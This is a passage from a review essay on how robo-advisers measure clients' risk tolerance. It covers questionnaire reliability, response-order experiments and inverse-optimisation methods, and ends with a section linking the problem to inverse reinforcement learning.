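Other research has found the same gap. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) combines results from many studies and estimates retest correlations after five years. *A Comparison of Financial Risk-Tolerance Assessment Methods in Predicting Subsequent Risk Tolerance* (Kwak and Grable, 2024) compares three measures in 365 financial decision-makers tested twice, six months apart: a 13-question scale, a single question about willingness to take financial risk, and a series of hypothetical gambles on family income. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability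 and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pools data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, by far the largest collection.

| Study | What the figure measures | Self-reported attitudes | Gambles and other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Retest after six months | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Mata and colleagues | Retest after five years | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| Kwak and Grable | Retest after six months | 0.74 (13 questions), 0.59 (one question) | 0.30 |
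| Bagaïni and colleagues | Reliability estimated from a model | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The self-report figures are decent by the standards of psychology. Mata and colleagues put the ten-year stability of the main personality traits at about 0.6, only slightly higher than that of self-reported risk preference. But 0.61 is below Grable's minimum for decisions about individuals. Most of the attitude measures that Bagaïni and colleagues collected were single questions, and they found longer measures considerably more reliable.

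Agreement between methods is much weaker than stability over time. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a minimum correlation of 0.5 for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.41 between pairs of attitude measures and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. A client who took an attitude questionnaire with one robo-adviser and a lottery task with another could easily get two unrelated results, even if both accurately recorded what the client did.

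### Whether scores predict behaviour

A score that stays the same for years is of little use to an adviser if it is unrelated to what the client does. Kwak and Grable compared people's scores in the first survey with the share of savings they reported holding in stocks and other risky assets in the second. The correlation was 0.41 for the 13-question scale, 0.44 for the single question and 0.17 for the gambles. Under the guidelines in Grable's review, a correlation above 0.35 is useful. The scale and the single question both remained strong predictors after Kwak and Grable controlled for income, wealth, education and age.

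An invented example in Grable's review shows roughly what a correlation of this size means for clients. A questionnaire rates 50 clients as having high risk tolerance and 50 as having low risk tolerance. When the market falls, 40 of the high-tolerance clients keep or add to their stocks and 10 reduce them. Of the low-tolerance clients, 20 keep or add to their stocks and 30 reduce them.

In this example, the correlation between rating and behaviour is 0.41. The questionnaire is right about 70 clients, while assuming that everyone would keep their investments would have been right about 60. However, one in five of the clients rated as bold sold.

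Whether someone holds stocks in an ordinary month is also much easier to predict than whether they will stay calm in a crash. Kwak and Grable asked about holdings only in the second survey, so some people may have judged their own willingness by what they already owned. That would produce a correlation even if the attitude had no influence on the portfolio. It might also explain why one blunt question about financial risk did as well as 13 questions.

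Evidence from outside finance is more encouraging. Mata and colleagues cite research in which self-reports and acquaintances' reports of risk-taking or related traits predicted outcomes such as drug use and financial security, even after allowing for intelligence or social background. They found no sign that behavioural tasks predict better. But they agree with Bagaïni and colleagues that too few studies of this kind exist, especially ones with objective outcomes such as actual portfolios.

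### What changes when markets fall

Studies of the 2008 crisis mostly found small changes in investors' risk tolerance. If tolerance collapsed in every crash, a profile from a calm year would be a poor guide to what a client can stand. *Individual financial risk tolerance and the global financial crisis* tracked investors' scores and concluded that tolerance was reasonably stable in the short term, contrary to the popular view that it swings with the market. *Retirement investor risk tolerance in tranquil and crisis periods* (2011) estimated savers' risk aversion from choices in an experiment and found that it rose slightly on average between early 2007 and late 2008.

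The results vary somewhat. *Stock Market Volatility and Changes in Financial Risk Tolerance* (2017) found some association between market swings and changes in scores during the same crisis, but the evidence supported it only 64% of the time.

The effect of the 2020 crash on risk tolerance is harder to assess. Kwak and Grable cite research that found people more risk-averse during the pandemic. The scores in their own study did not change significantly, but their first survey was in October 2020, months after share prices fell, so it can't show whether attitudes had changed and then returned to normal by then.

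Yet many investors with high risk-tolerance ratings in 2007 sold their stocks in 2008 and 2009, according to a research review by Sivarajan and De Bruijn, whose work Swedroe (2021) summarises in *How useful are risk tolerance questionnaires?* Sivarajan and De Bruijn also surveyed 192 mostly wealthy investors and 155 advisers in Canada, and found that expectations about returns were a significant predictor of how much risk people took. They suggest that attitudes to risk may stay fairly stable in a crisis while expectations change.

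The mean-variance formula shows how large that effect could be. In the earlier example, an investor with γ = 2 wanted about 77% in stocks. Suppose a crash convinces this investor that stocks will earn only 3 percentage points more than safe assets instead of 5, and that stock volatility will be 25% instead of 18%. The ideal share in stocks drops to 24%, even though γ hasn't changed.

The firm needs a new risk profile for a client who has become less willing to bear losses. If the client has instead become pessimistic, the firm can compare the client's forecast with its own and discuss the difference before anyone sells.

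Many questionnaires can't separate risk tolerance from expectations about the market. What someone would do after stocks lose a quarter of their value depends partly on whether they expect a recovery. The Schwab quiz's question about five hypothetical programs separates them better because it states the average return and the worst case. But choices with stated odds closely resemble the gambles that did so badly on retest.

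A high retest correlation also doesn't rule out a general shift. If every client's score fell by 10 points, the correlation would still be perfect because the differences between clients would stay the same. But a robo-adviser with fixed score boundaries between portfolios would move many of them to a more cautious one. The small average changes in 2008 are therefore important evidence that a correlation can't provide, although individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

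### A stable trait, or a preference made in the asking

These findings could mean that people have a stable attitude to risk, which brief questionnaires and artificial tasks measure badly. They could also mean that people partly construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. More and better questions should help a service measure a stable attitude more accurately, but if people form the preference during the questioning, a longer form may only make their answers to that particular form more consistent.

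The best evidence that risk preference is a stable trait comes from combining many measures. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference from their 39 measures, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from many tests. The factor's retest correlation was 0.85, higher than that of almost any single measure.

Kwak and Grable's results suggest the same thing. The α of their 13-question scale was 0.73 in the first survey and 0.76 in the second. With that much measurement error, the retest correlation would be only about 0.75 (the square root of 0.73 × 0.76) even if nobody's attitudes had changed. The actual correlation was 0.74, so measurement error could account for nearly all the apparent change. This evidence is only suggestive, because people may remember their earlier answers or misread the same question in the same way twice.

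*A longitudinal study of financial risk tolerance* followed readers of an investment magazine for five years and found only small annual changes in their risk tolerance. *The intertemporal persistence of Risk Tolerance Scores* found that first scores in an international panel explained more than 60% of the variation in retest scores.

The main evidence for the other reading is that the methods disagree. If every method captured the same attitude plus random error, correcting for the error should bring the results together. Frey and colleagues made that correction, and the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained. Using their average figures, the correction raises the correlation only from 0.06 to about 0.11. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. So the methods must be measuring partly different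 things.

This is more a reason to doubt the tasks than the questionnaires. Mata and colleagues point out that some tasks also depend on learning and memory, so older people can look bolder or more cautious than younger ones depending on the task. Frey and colleagues suggest that each task prompts people to construct a preference suited to its format, while questionnaires lead them to recall how they have behaved in real life. They reject the idea that self-reports are consistent only because people have a consistent self-image. In research on the related trait of impulsivity, people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks.

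If memory makes self-reports stable, they should work least well for people with no relevant experience to remember. The parent in the first example had never owned stocks, so this client has no past crash to recall when asked about a 25% fall and may well make up an answer on the spot. Many people who open their first investment account with a robo-adviser are in the same position.

The general factor is also less suited to a robo-adviser's needs than its 0.85 suggests. Measuring it took a day of testing. The researchers' model explained only 31% of the variation in the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor reflects smoking and thrill-seeking as well as money. Financial risk-taking had its own factor, but the separate factors were substantially less stable than the general one.

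Defenders of psychometric scales say that a well-built questionnaire gives fairly stable results and predicts how people invest. The evidence supports them for scales of 13 to 25 tested questions, especially for comparing one person's risk tolerance with another's. It doesn't cover the handful of untested questions that many services ask.

Even a good scale can show that a client is more willing to take risks than 70% of other people without showing whether that client should have 55% or 75% in stocks. Kwak and Grable acknowledge that such scores are hard to translate into the portfolios of finance theory, and the audits showed how differently services do it. A client may have had a stable attitude to risk for decades but no view about the percentage to hold in stocks until being asked online.

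## Experiments that change the questions

If people partly work out their attitude to risk while reading a form, a different form should produce different answers. Researchers can test this with randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets which version of a question. If the answers then differ by more than luck would explain, the difference must come from the question rather than the people.

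### The same options in reverse

The most direct test for robo-advisers is *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, by Hongjun Yan of DePaul University and six co-authors. It begins with a survey of 3,146 members of the American Association of Individual Investors, in the week before the 2020 presidential election. About 92% of them had invested for more than 20 years. Respondents chose how large a fall in a $100,000 investment they could tolerate over a year, with options from 10% to 40%. When the 40% option was listed last, 28% of people chose it, compared with 39% when it was listed first.

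The order also affected answers about investment horizon, which services usually treat as a fact about the client's risk capacity. The longest option, "Beyond my lifespan", drew 35% of people when it came last and 50% when it came first. Answers about age, gender, education and place of residence hardly changed. Yan and colleagues suggest that people start from the first option they read and don't move far enough away from it, especially when they are unsure. Nine of the ten questions about preferences, plans or opinions showed the effect. The exception was the question of whether masks protect against COVID-19, on which most people had probably already made up their minds.

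Listing the highest return first also raised the average stock market forecast by 0.95 percentage points. That is about the same as the gap in forecasts between people who knew someone severely ill with COVID-19 and people who knew nobody with the disease. A form that lists the boldest options first could therefore make clients look both more tolerant of risk and more optimistic than they are.

### A trial with real money

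Nothing depended on the survey answers, so people may not have thought hard about them. Yan and colleagues therefore ran a trial with an unnamed Chinese robo-adviser that has about 150,000 clients. It asks each client 11 questions, and the answers add up to a score between 18 and 89, which places the client in one of five risk categories.

From October to December 2024, the client's account number determined the order of the options. Clients with even numbers saw the most cautious option first in each list, and clients with odd numbers saw the boldest first. Account numbers should have nothing to do with attitudes to risk, and two checks support this. The two groups had similar ages, holdings and previous risk scores, and among 3,142 people who joined after the firm had stopped varying the order, clients with odd and even numbers had nearly the same scores.

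In total, 7,141 people completed the questionnaire. Most were clients who already held robo-advised products and whom the firm had prompted to retake it.

| | Cautious options first | Bold options first |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3,542 | 3,599 |
| Average risk score | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| In the highest risk category | 48% | 57% |
| In the lowest risk category | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Bought robo-advised products | 25.7% | 23.2% |
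| Average purchase among those buyers | RMB 25,700 | RMB 30,140 |

The average scores differed by 3.35 points, a quarter of a standard deviation. But the highest category starts at 69, close to the average, so this small shift moved many people into it.

Yan and colleagues propose two ways a higher category could change what people buy. One is nudging. Clients in the highest category get a report that begins "Your risk profile is 'Aggressive'", and one of the firm's three robo-advised strategies has the same name. That strategy's target is 47% in stocks, compared with 33% for the "Balanced" strategy and 24% for the "Stable" one. Clients in the category below can still choose the aggressive strategy, but they see a warning first.

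The other is a purchase limit: clients normally can't buy products the firm rates as riskier than their category unless they retake the questionnaire and score high enough. Clients in the lowest category can't invest in stocks at all. Reversing the options therefore changed access to the stock market for about 2.3% of users, according to the researchers' slides from May 2026.

### How much the purchases changed

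Among the 1,746 people who bought robo-advised products, reversing the options raised investment in the aggressive strategy by an average of RMB 3,280 (about $470), or 12% of the average purchase of RMB 27,830. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about RMB 6,500. Among clients who picked their own funds on the platform, purchases of the riskiest products rose by RMB 3,090, or 6% of the average purchase, but the evidence for this increase is weaker.

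Reversing the options also made people 2.54 percentage points less likely to buy any robo-advised product, a fall of about a tenth. Purchase limits can't explain this, because people in higher categories face fewer of them. Yan and colleagues think the nudge backfired because some people found the suggested strategies too risky and decided not to invest.

They support this with an estimate that people became 30 percentage points less likely to invest if the order of the options moved them into the highest category. But that figure is essentially the 2.54-point drop divided by the 9-point rise in the share of people in the highest category, so it restates the result and doesn't test the explanation. Asking the people who didn't invest why would be a better test.

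The drop in participation also complicates the RMB 3,280 estimate, which compares only buyers, because the order of the options affected who bought. Suppose ten people buy, and the most cautious of them puts nothing into the aggressive strategy. If that person drops out, the average amount buyers put into the strategy rises by 11%, although none of the other nine has invested more. Some of the measured increase may have arisen this way.

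For an individual client, dropping out could cost more than taking too much risk. Under the mean-variance assumptions used earlier, a client whose ideal share in stocks is 33% loses about 0.15 percentage points of return a year by holding 47%, and about 0.8 points by staying in cash. But most people in the trial already held robo-advised products, so those who bought nothing new weren't necessarily out of the market.

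The trial's public registration, *Response-Order Effects in a Financial Market* (2024), listed the effect on investment returns as part of the ultimate goal. Yan and colleagues had data only up to April 2025, which was too early to judge returns, and they leave that question to longer trials. The public entry also doesn't mention participation, so it doesn't show whether the researchers had planned that analysis.

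Yan and colleagues expect a stronger effect in the United States, where robo-advisers usually trade without asking the client to approve each transaction. This is plausible but untested, though an American who thinks a recommended portfolio is too risky can still decline to open the account.

### Letting people sample the returns

Other experiments change how people learn about an investment. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (2013), Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley compared four methods: numerical descriptions, graphs, "experience sampling" (drawing possible returns one at a time), and a "risk tool" that combines the other three. People who used the risk tool put more money into the risky fund on average.

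A short series of draws can mislead, though. Participants in that study drew an average of 14.5 returns themselves before the computer showed them the rest, and someone who draws 14 has about an even chance of never seeing a one-in-twenty loss. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) largely removed this problem by having each person draw 130. In their main experiment, 105 students in Zurich read a full description of the returns and chose one of five products, which ranged from a guaranteed return to a stock index with no protection. When they chose again after the draws, about 35% switched to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one, although the draws only repeated what they had already read.

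A later experiment tested whether the change lasts. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?*, randomly assigned 551 people in Germany to one of three presentations of the same investment over seven years. People who got a description with a chart put 43.8% of their money into the risky asset, and those who saw simulated final results put in 51.6%. With the experiment's returns, the mean-variance formula gives a γ of about 4.2 for the first group and 3.5 for the second.

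The third group also saw interim gains and losses. They put in 49.8%, which was not significantly less than the group that saw only final results, even though earlier research had found that people take less risk when they see results often.

Participants then managed the investment for 14 rounds, each representing half a year. The group that had started with a description gradually took more risk as results came in, and eventually caught up with the others. People therefore seem to have learned early from the simulation what they would otherwise have learned from experience. That is a good reason to trust the later answer more, although returns in real markets, unlike those in the experiment, may not match a simulation. Reversing a list of options gives people no such information, so it is no reason to prefer the new answer.

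Simulated returns may not show people how a loss will feel. Some earlier studies found that losses hurt less than people expect, which would make clients look too cautious when a form asks them to imagine a loss. Rumpf (2020), in *Essays on Private Investors' Decision-Making and Financial Advice*, had people rate the same returns before and after they occurred and found a small gap of this kind in only one of three experiments. The money was virtual, with real payments only by lottery at the end, so the losses may not have felt real.

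### When people know that an algorithm will use their answers

Clients might answer differently if they know that software will act on their answers. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) provides some evidence from an online experiment in which 1,000 people in the UK chose one of five lotteries that paid real money. About two-thirds knew beforehand that their choice would calibrate an algorithm for a ten-week investment experiment. The others knew nothing about an algorithm.

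Among the 742 people who went on to invest, the groups did not differ significantly in the risk they had chosen, so the knowledge seems to have made little difference. But the lottery already gave everyone a reason to choose carefully, and it had no sales material or suggestive labels.

From the fourth week, the algorithm recommended holding 76% in a cash-like asset for someone who had picked the third lottery, but only 19% for someone who had picked the fourth.

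The algorithm gave one group advice only, and invested automatically for another group unless the person overrode it. Lambrecht and colleagues calculated how far each person's investments fell short of the ideal. The average shortfall was equivalent to £10.00 of the £50 starting sum for people without an algorithm, £5.37 for those with advice and £2.55 for those with automatic investing.

However, the ideal came from the same lottery choice that calibrated the algorithm. If that choice misrepresented someone's attitude to risk, following the algorithm would still count as a success and overriding it as a mistake. The results show that automatic investing carries out a risk profile effectively, whether or not the profile is right.

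### Steering that looks like the client's own preference

Yan and colleagues argue that a robo-adviser could exploit the response-order effect. A firm that earned more from risky products could list the most risk-tolerant answers first, get higher risk scores and recommend those products. Each client's file would show a portfolio that matched the client's answers. In the Schwab case the SEC could point to misleading statements about cash, but a firm that only reversed the order of its answer options would not have to say anything false.

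The trial supports the first part of this argument, because the order of the options changed people's categories and some of their purchases. It isn't evidence that any firm does this on purpose. According to the registration, this firm normally used the original order, with the cautious options first, which is the opposite of what a firm eager to sell riskier investments would choose.

Bohui Zhang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, discussed the study at a conference in May 2026 and listed evidence that could support a stronger charge. It would help to know whether a firm shows different orders to different users, and whether it earns more from some products or risk categories than from others. It would be even more revealing if a firm's records showed that it had tested both orders and kept the one that brought in more fees, because the firm would then have known what the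 order did.

Steering customers toward risky products might not be profitable. Robo-advised purchases averaged about RMB 6,600 per person, counting those who bought nothing, when the cautious options came first and RMB 7,000 when the bold ones did. That difference could be due to chance. A firm would profit from steering only if it earned enough extra on the risky products to make up for the customers it put off.

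Zhang also questions whether "bias" is the right word. If clients have no idea how much risk they can tolerate, perhaps any answer is as good as another, and they should be equally happy with any portfolio. But the drop in participation suggests that at least some clients were not indifferent. Even when a client has no preference, a firm with a duty of loyalty shouldn't choose for them based on the fees it would earn.

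But Zhang is right that the original order isn't neutral either. It may pull people towards caution, just as the reverse order pulls them towards risk. Both scores may be wrong, so the 3.35-point gap between them doesn't show how far either is from the client's real attitude.

### Whether better questionnaires remove the effect

Randomising the order would stop a firm from choosing the direction of the error. It would also give a fairly accurate average for a large group, because the errors in the two halves would roughly cancel. It wouldn't help an individual client, whose chance of being placed in the highest category would still depend partly on which order they were given.

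For individuals, Yan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking two different questions about risk tolerance, one with the boldest option first and one with it last, and averaging the results. The errors caused by the order of the options cancel only if they are about the same size, and they may not be if a client is more certain about one question than the other. A client who picks the top option both times will also have given contradictory answers, which FINRA advises firms to resolve rather than average. The two questions might therefore work better for identifying clients the firm should talk to.

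A simpler check is to ask clients how sure they are. The US survey did this after several questions, and Zhang suggests using those answers to see whether the order matters most to people who are unsure.

Repeating the whole questionnaire won't help if the options stay in the same order, because the same error can recur and make the score look reliable. Repetition may also cause problems. Existing clients in the Chinese trial scored about 50 on average before the trial and about 68 at the end, a rise more than five times the order effect. The cause is unclear. The firm may have changed its scoring, or clients may have learned which answers let them buy more products.

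*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) tested whether explaining a recommended risk profile changes clients' choices, in a randomised trial covering 4,645 savings contracts at a French robo-adviser. Some clients saw a chart of the typical traits of people with their recommended profile, such as a long horizon or a high income, while others saw only the recommendation. The chart made no measurable difference to how many clients accepted the profile or how far the others moved from it. An explanation might help clients notice a wrong profile, but the trial didn't identify which profiles were wrong, so it can't show directly whether this happened. Still, if many clients had failed to recognise themselves in the chart, overrides should have increased, unless the chart reassured a similar number of others.

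Explaining the products themselves may work better. In their Zurich experiments, Bradbury and colleagues listed the five products from safest to riskiest for some students and in the reverse order for others, and found no difference between the two groups' choices. They tested 535 students across all the experiments, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the order may have mattered less because each student had seen what every product would pay in good and bad years.

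Inferring risk tolerance from what clients buy wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. In the Chinese trial, the order of the options affected purchases as well as answers, so an estimate based on purchases would partly reflect how the firm arranged its questionnaire.

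## Inferring risk preferences from what people do

If a client's answers depend on how a firm words its form, the firm could rely less on the answers and more on what the client does with money. Economists call this approach revealed preference. People tend to accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones, so real choices may be a better guide. A robo-adviser already has its clients' account records.

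Researchers have worked out several mathematically sound ways to estimate γ from such records, but these rely on assumptions about what clients believe and what mistakes they make.

### Working backwards from a portfolio

Portfolio software normally starts with γ and a market forecast and finds the best portfolio. Inverse optimisation starts with the portfolio and the forecast and finds the γ that would make that portfolio the best one. Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, developed a version that they hope robo-advisers will use. With one stock fund and one safe asset, it amounts to rearranging the portfolio formula:

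γ = expected excess return / (share in stocks × variance)

With many assets, the software uses past prices to estimate each asset's expected return and how the assets move together. It then looks for the γ whose ideal portfolio is closest to the one the investor holds. When the investor's portfolio changes, the software revises its estimate, with a penalty for moving far from the previous one.

Yu and colleagues estimate risk tolerance, which in their model is 1/γ. Suppose the previous estimate was 0.5 (a γ of 2) and the client now holds 40% in stocks. Under the usual assumptions of a 5% excess return and 18% volatility, that holding implies a risk tolerance of 0.26. If the software weights the old estimate and the new evidence equally, the revised estimate is 0.38, or a γ of 2.6.

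An all-stock portfolio reveals only an upper limit on the risk aversion of a client who can't borrow. The client's γ could be anything up to about 1.5, because every client in that range would choose the same portfolio.

Yu and colleagues first tested the method on portfolios they had generated from known levels of risk tolerance, and it recovered those levels almost perfectly. Because these portfolios were optimal by design, the result confirms the calculation but not the assumption that investors choose the best portfolio. They then used portfolios that a separate trading algorithm had built to reach target returns of 10%, 20% or 30% a year. Higher targets generally led to higher estimates of risk tolerance, although some estimates fluctuated erratically in March 2020.

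The last test estimated risk tolerance from the holdings of seven mutual funds. The resulting ranking mostly matched the ranking by beta, a standard measure of how strongly a fund moves with the market. But two of the funds track the S&P 500 index, and their estimated risk tolerance varied between 0.2 and 0.5, equivalent to a γ between 5 and 2. Index funds copy their index regardless of how their managers feel about risk, so most of that variation must come from the market estimates.

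### One portfolio, several explanations

The same difficulty is worse with a human client, because the firm can't see the client's market forecast. Suppose a client holds 40% in stocks and the adviser expects stocks to earn 5 percentage points more than safe assets, with a volatility of 18%. The table shows four possible reasons for the client's choice, the γ each implies, and the share in stocks that would then be best if the adviser's forecast is right.

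| Why the client holds 40% in stocks | Implied γ | Best share under the adviser's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expects an excess return of 5% and chose carefully | 3.9 | 40% |
| Expects an excess return of only 2% | 1.5 | 100% |
| Expects 5%, but thinks volatility is 25% | 2.0 | 77% |
| Expects 5% and wants 60%, but hasn't got round to moving the money | 2.6 | 60% |

This is the identification problem, in which different combinations of preferences, beliefs and mistakes can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the first explanation is true but the adviser assumes the second. It infers a γ of 1.5, applies its own 5% forecast and puts the client entirely in stocks. For a client whose γ is 3.9, that costs 2.25 percentage points of return a year compared with staying at 40%, and is worse than holding no stocks. If stocks then fall by 40%, the client loses 40% of the account instead of 16%.

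The opposite mistake costs less. If the client's γ is 1.5 but the adviser infers 3.9, the client stays at 40% when 100% would be best, which costs 0.9 points a year.

An adviser could avoid guessing by assuming that clients share its forecast. But the forecast then cancels out, and the adviser recommends the 40% in stocks that the client already holds. Inverse optimisation would still help adjust the portfolio when the outlook changes, but it could not show that the client had the wrong amount in stocks to begin with.

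Watching the client for longer may not help either, because growing pessimism and growing risk aversion lead to the same trades. The firm could ask what return the client expects, but the response-order effect distorts those answers too. For a client with 40% in stocks, the 0.95-point shift in forecasts that Yan and colleagues found would change the inferred γ by about 0.7. In slides from 2020, Capponi and colleagues list separating risk aversion from clients' expectations as future research.

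In real accounts, a client's portfolio may also reflect someone else's preferences. Thompson, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Financial Advice*, compared stated and actual risk for 27,644 clients of human advisers at a Canadian investment dealer. They estimated a one-in-a-hundred loss for the mix of risk categories in each client's profile and for the mix the client held. The median was about 12.2% for the profiles and 10.9% for the portfolios. On the day they examined most closely, 86.7% of clients were at or below their stated level of risk.

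Taken as revealed preference, this means most clients are more cautious than they say. But these clients could trade only through their advisers, and Thompson and colleagues think the advisers treated the stated profile as an upper limit. They point out that too little risk is easier to defend to regulators and lawyers than too much. Inverse optimisation on these accounts might therefore measure the advisers' caution. Foerster and colleagues found that Canadian advisers' own portfolios were the best predictor of their clients' portfolios, which makes this more likely.

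### Asking the client or acting alone

A service could occasionally let the client choose a portfolio and learn from the choice, instead of relying on old records. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) models an adviser that decides each month whether to ask the client to choose or to choose for them. Asking takes up the client's time but gives the adviser information it would otherwise have to estimate from earlier choices.

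In the model, the client's risk aversion depends on whether the market is in a state of low, medium or high volatility. When asked, the client picks the portfolio that suits their risk aversion at that moment, which varies randomly around its true level. The adviser infers the client's risk aversion from each choice and averages the results for each market state. After a set number of choices in a state, it invests without asking whenever that state returns.

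Alsabah and colleagues base the cost of asking a client on the value of an hour of the client's time. At the median US household's income, that hour is worth $29.51, or about 0.08% of an average account of $37,500. In their simulations, an adviser that asked five times in each state did almost as well within two years as one that had known the client's risk aversion from the start. Asking less often gave better results early on but worse ones later.

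Five choices give only a rough estimate of a client's risk aversion. The paper's scale, which is half of γ, runs from 2.2 to 8.3, and in the main simulation a single choice can be wrong by as much as 3, so the average of five choices has a standard error of about 0.8. An adviser would need nearly 5,000 choices in each state to be 95% sure of the client's position to the nearest 0.1. The simulated adviser presumably still does well because moderate errors do most clients little harm.

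The simulated adviser also beat investors who chose for themselves every month, even when choosing cost them nothing, because averaging removed their random mistakes. This result depends on the generous assumptions that clients are right on average and that the adviser knows how the market behaves. Alsabah and colleagues say their analysis extends easily to clients who consistently overestimate or underestimate their risk preference, but an adviser could correct for this only if it knew the size of the error.

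The comparison also puts investors at a disadvantage when it includes the cost of their time. Spending an hour a month on the portfolio would cost nearly 1% of the account a year, about four times the median robo-adviser's fee. Few people with $37,500 invested would spend that much time on it.

### How often to ask

In that model, the client's risk aversion in a given market state never changes, so an old estimate may be imprecise but can't go out of date. Capponi and colleagues let it change with age, economic conditions and events in the client's life. They also let recent returns distort what the client reports:

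reported γ = true γ × e^(−β × average surprise return)

The surprise return is how much better or worse stocks did each month than expected, averaged over the months since the last consultation. β measures how strongly the client reacts to it.

Suppose β is 4, the client's true γ is 4, and stocks return 10 percentage points less than expected in one month. If the adviser asks just before and just after that month, the client's second answer is a γ of about 6. If the adviser instead waits six months between questions and the other five months go as expected, the average monthly surprise is only −1.7 points, and the client reports about 4.3.

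A robo-adviser therefore has to ask often enough to catch real changes without picking up too many reactions to the latest returns. Capponi and colleagues prove that a single interval between consultations minimizes an approximate version of their error measure. With their illustrative settings, which include a 5% chance each month that the client's circumstances change, their formula gives a best interval of about four months. The average error in risk tolerance is then about 12%, compared with 18% for monthly or yearly consultations.

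The reasoning matters more than the exact interval, because the settings don't come from data on real clients. The reasoning suggests that a robo-adviser should be wary of a client who asks for a new risk profile just after a crash. Under a similar policy, Wealthfront allowed one change of risk score a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three in a year to try another manager.

Removing the distortion may be better than asking less often. The modelled adviser can see the same returns as the client and, according to the slides, knows β from the start, so it could calculate the distortion. The case for asking less often is stronger when a firm knows that clients overreact but doesn't know by how much.

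Capponi and colleagues suggest estimating the settings from the past portfolios of investors who manage their own money, assuming those portfolios were optimal. That would bring back the identification problem, because a change in an investor's forecast would look like a change in γ.

### Scoring recommendations

In more recent work, clients judge a proposal instead of choosing a portfolio. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) describes an adviser that starts with a guess at γ and shows the client a matching investment, for example as possible gains and losses with their probabilities. The client scores it and says whether it is too cautious or too bold. In the model, the score falls steadily as the guess gets further from the client's true γ, so one accurate score and a direction are enough to identify γ.

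Real scores would contain errors, so Wang and Wong compare an adviser that uses only the latest score with one that averages the evidence so far. In one simulation, where the client had a 40% chance of an emotional or health-related shock each time, the first adviser's score dropped from 99% to 43% between one proposal and the next. The second adviser's score reached 99.7% by the ninth.

Averaging works here because the simulated errors cancel out, but errors from the response-order effect might not. Averaging can also hide real changes in a client's attitude. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found this trade-off in attempts to make language models' financial advice more consistent.

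Wang and Wong's adviser also tells the client its market forecast, and the model assumes that the client uses this forecast to judge each proposal. Stating the probabilities should make that assumption more realistic. But a client who privately expects lower returns than the forecast may still give a risky portfolio a low score, and the adviser will then overestimate the client's risk aversion.

Other researchers are working on the same problem. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to other risk measures. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies a new elicitation method to a robo-adviser whose user has a "true" utility function that the researchers chose.

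The table lists the evidence each approach used. Only Thompson and colleagues had data on individual clients, and they measured the gap between stated and actual risk but did not estimate γ.

| Work | What the adviser or researcher observes | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Portfolios and past prices | Portfolios made by algorithms, seven mutual funds |
| Alsabah and colleagues | Occasional portfolio choices | Simulated investors |
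| Capponi and colleagues | Risk aversion as the client reports it | Theory and simulation |
| Wang and Wong | Scores for proposed investments | Theory and simulated clients |
| *Maximum Utility Split Method* | The user's choices or feedback | A user with an assumed utility function |
| Thompson and colleagues | Stated risk profiles and actual holdings | 27,644 clients of human advisers |

A simulated client behaves as the model assumes, so a simulation can show that a method works if those assumptions are true, but it can't test them. A better test would be to estimate each client's γ from several years of records, predict what the client did next, and check whether that prediction was more accurate than one based on a questionnaire. The service that Brière and Bianchi studied records which proposals savers accept or reject, so data for such a test may exist.

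### The same problem in AI research

The general version of this task is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers describe the behaviour with a policy, which specifies an action for every situation, and the goals with a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a score. For an investor, the policy might be the portfolio held in each state of the market, and the reward function would be the mean-variance score with its γ.

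Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two basic difficulties. Several reward functions can usually explain the same policy. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn their goals into actions. One common model assumes that people always choose the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes.

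Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine inference without any such model. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that every reward function fits the person's behaviour if combined with a suitable planner. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

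Three of their constructions have simple equivalents for the client with 40% in stocks, and each fits the client's behaviour perfectly. The client might have no preferences and hold 40% out of habit, might want exactly 40% for its own sake, or might hate holding 40% but always do the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The three strange explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account must describe both the person's goals and their biases. Reversing both the goals and the planner of the realistic account gives an explanation that is about as simple but has the opposite preferences. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program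 length depends on the programming language and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

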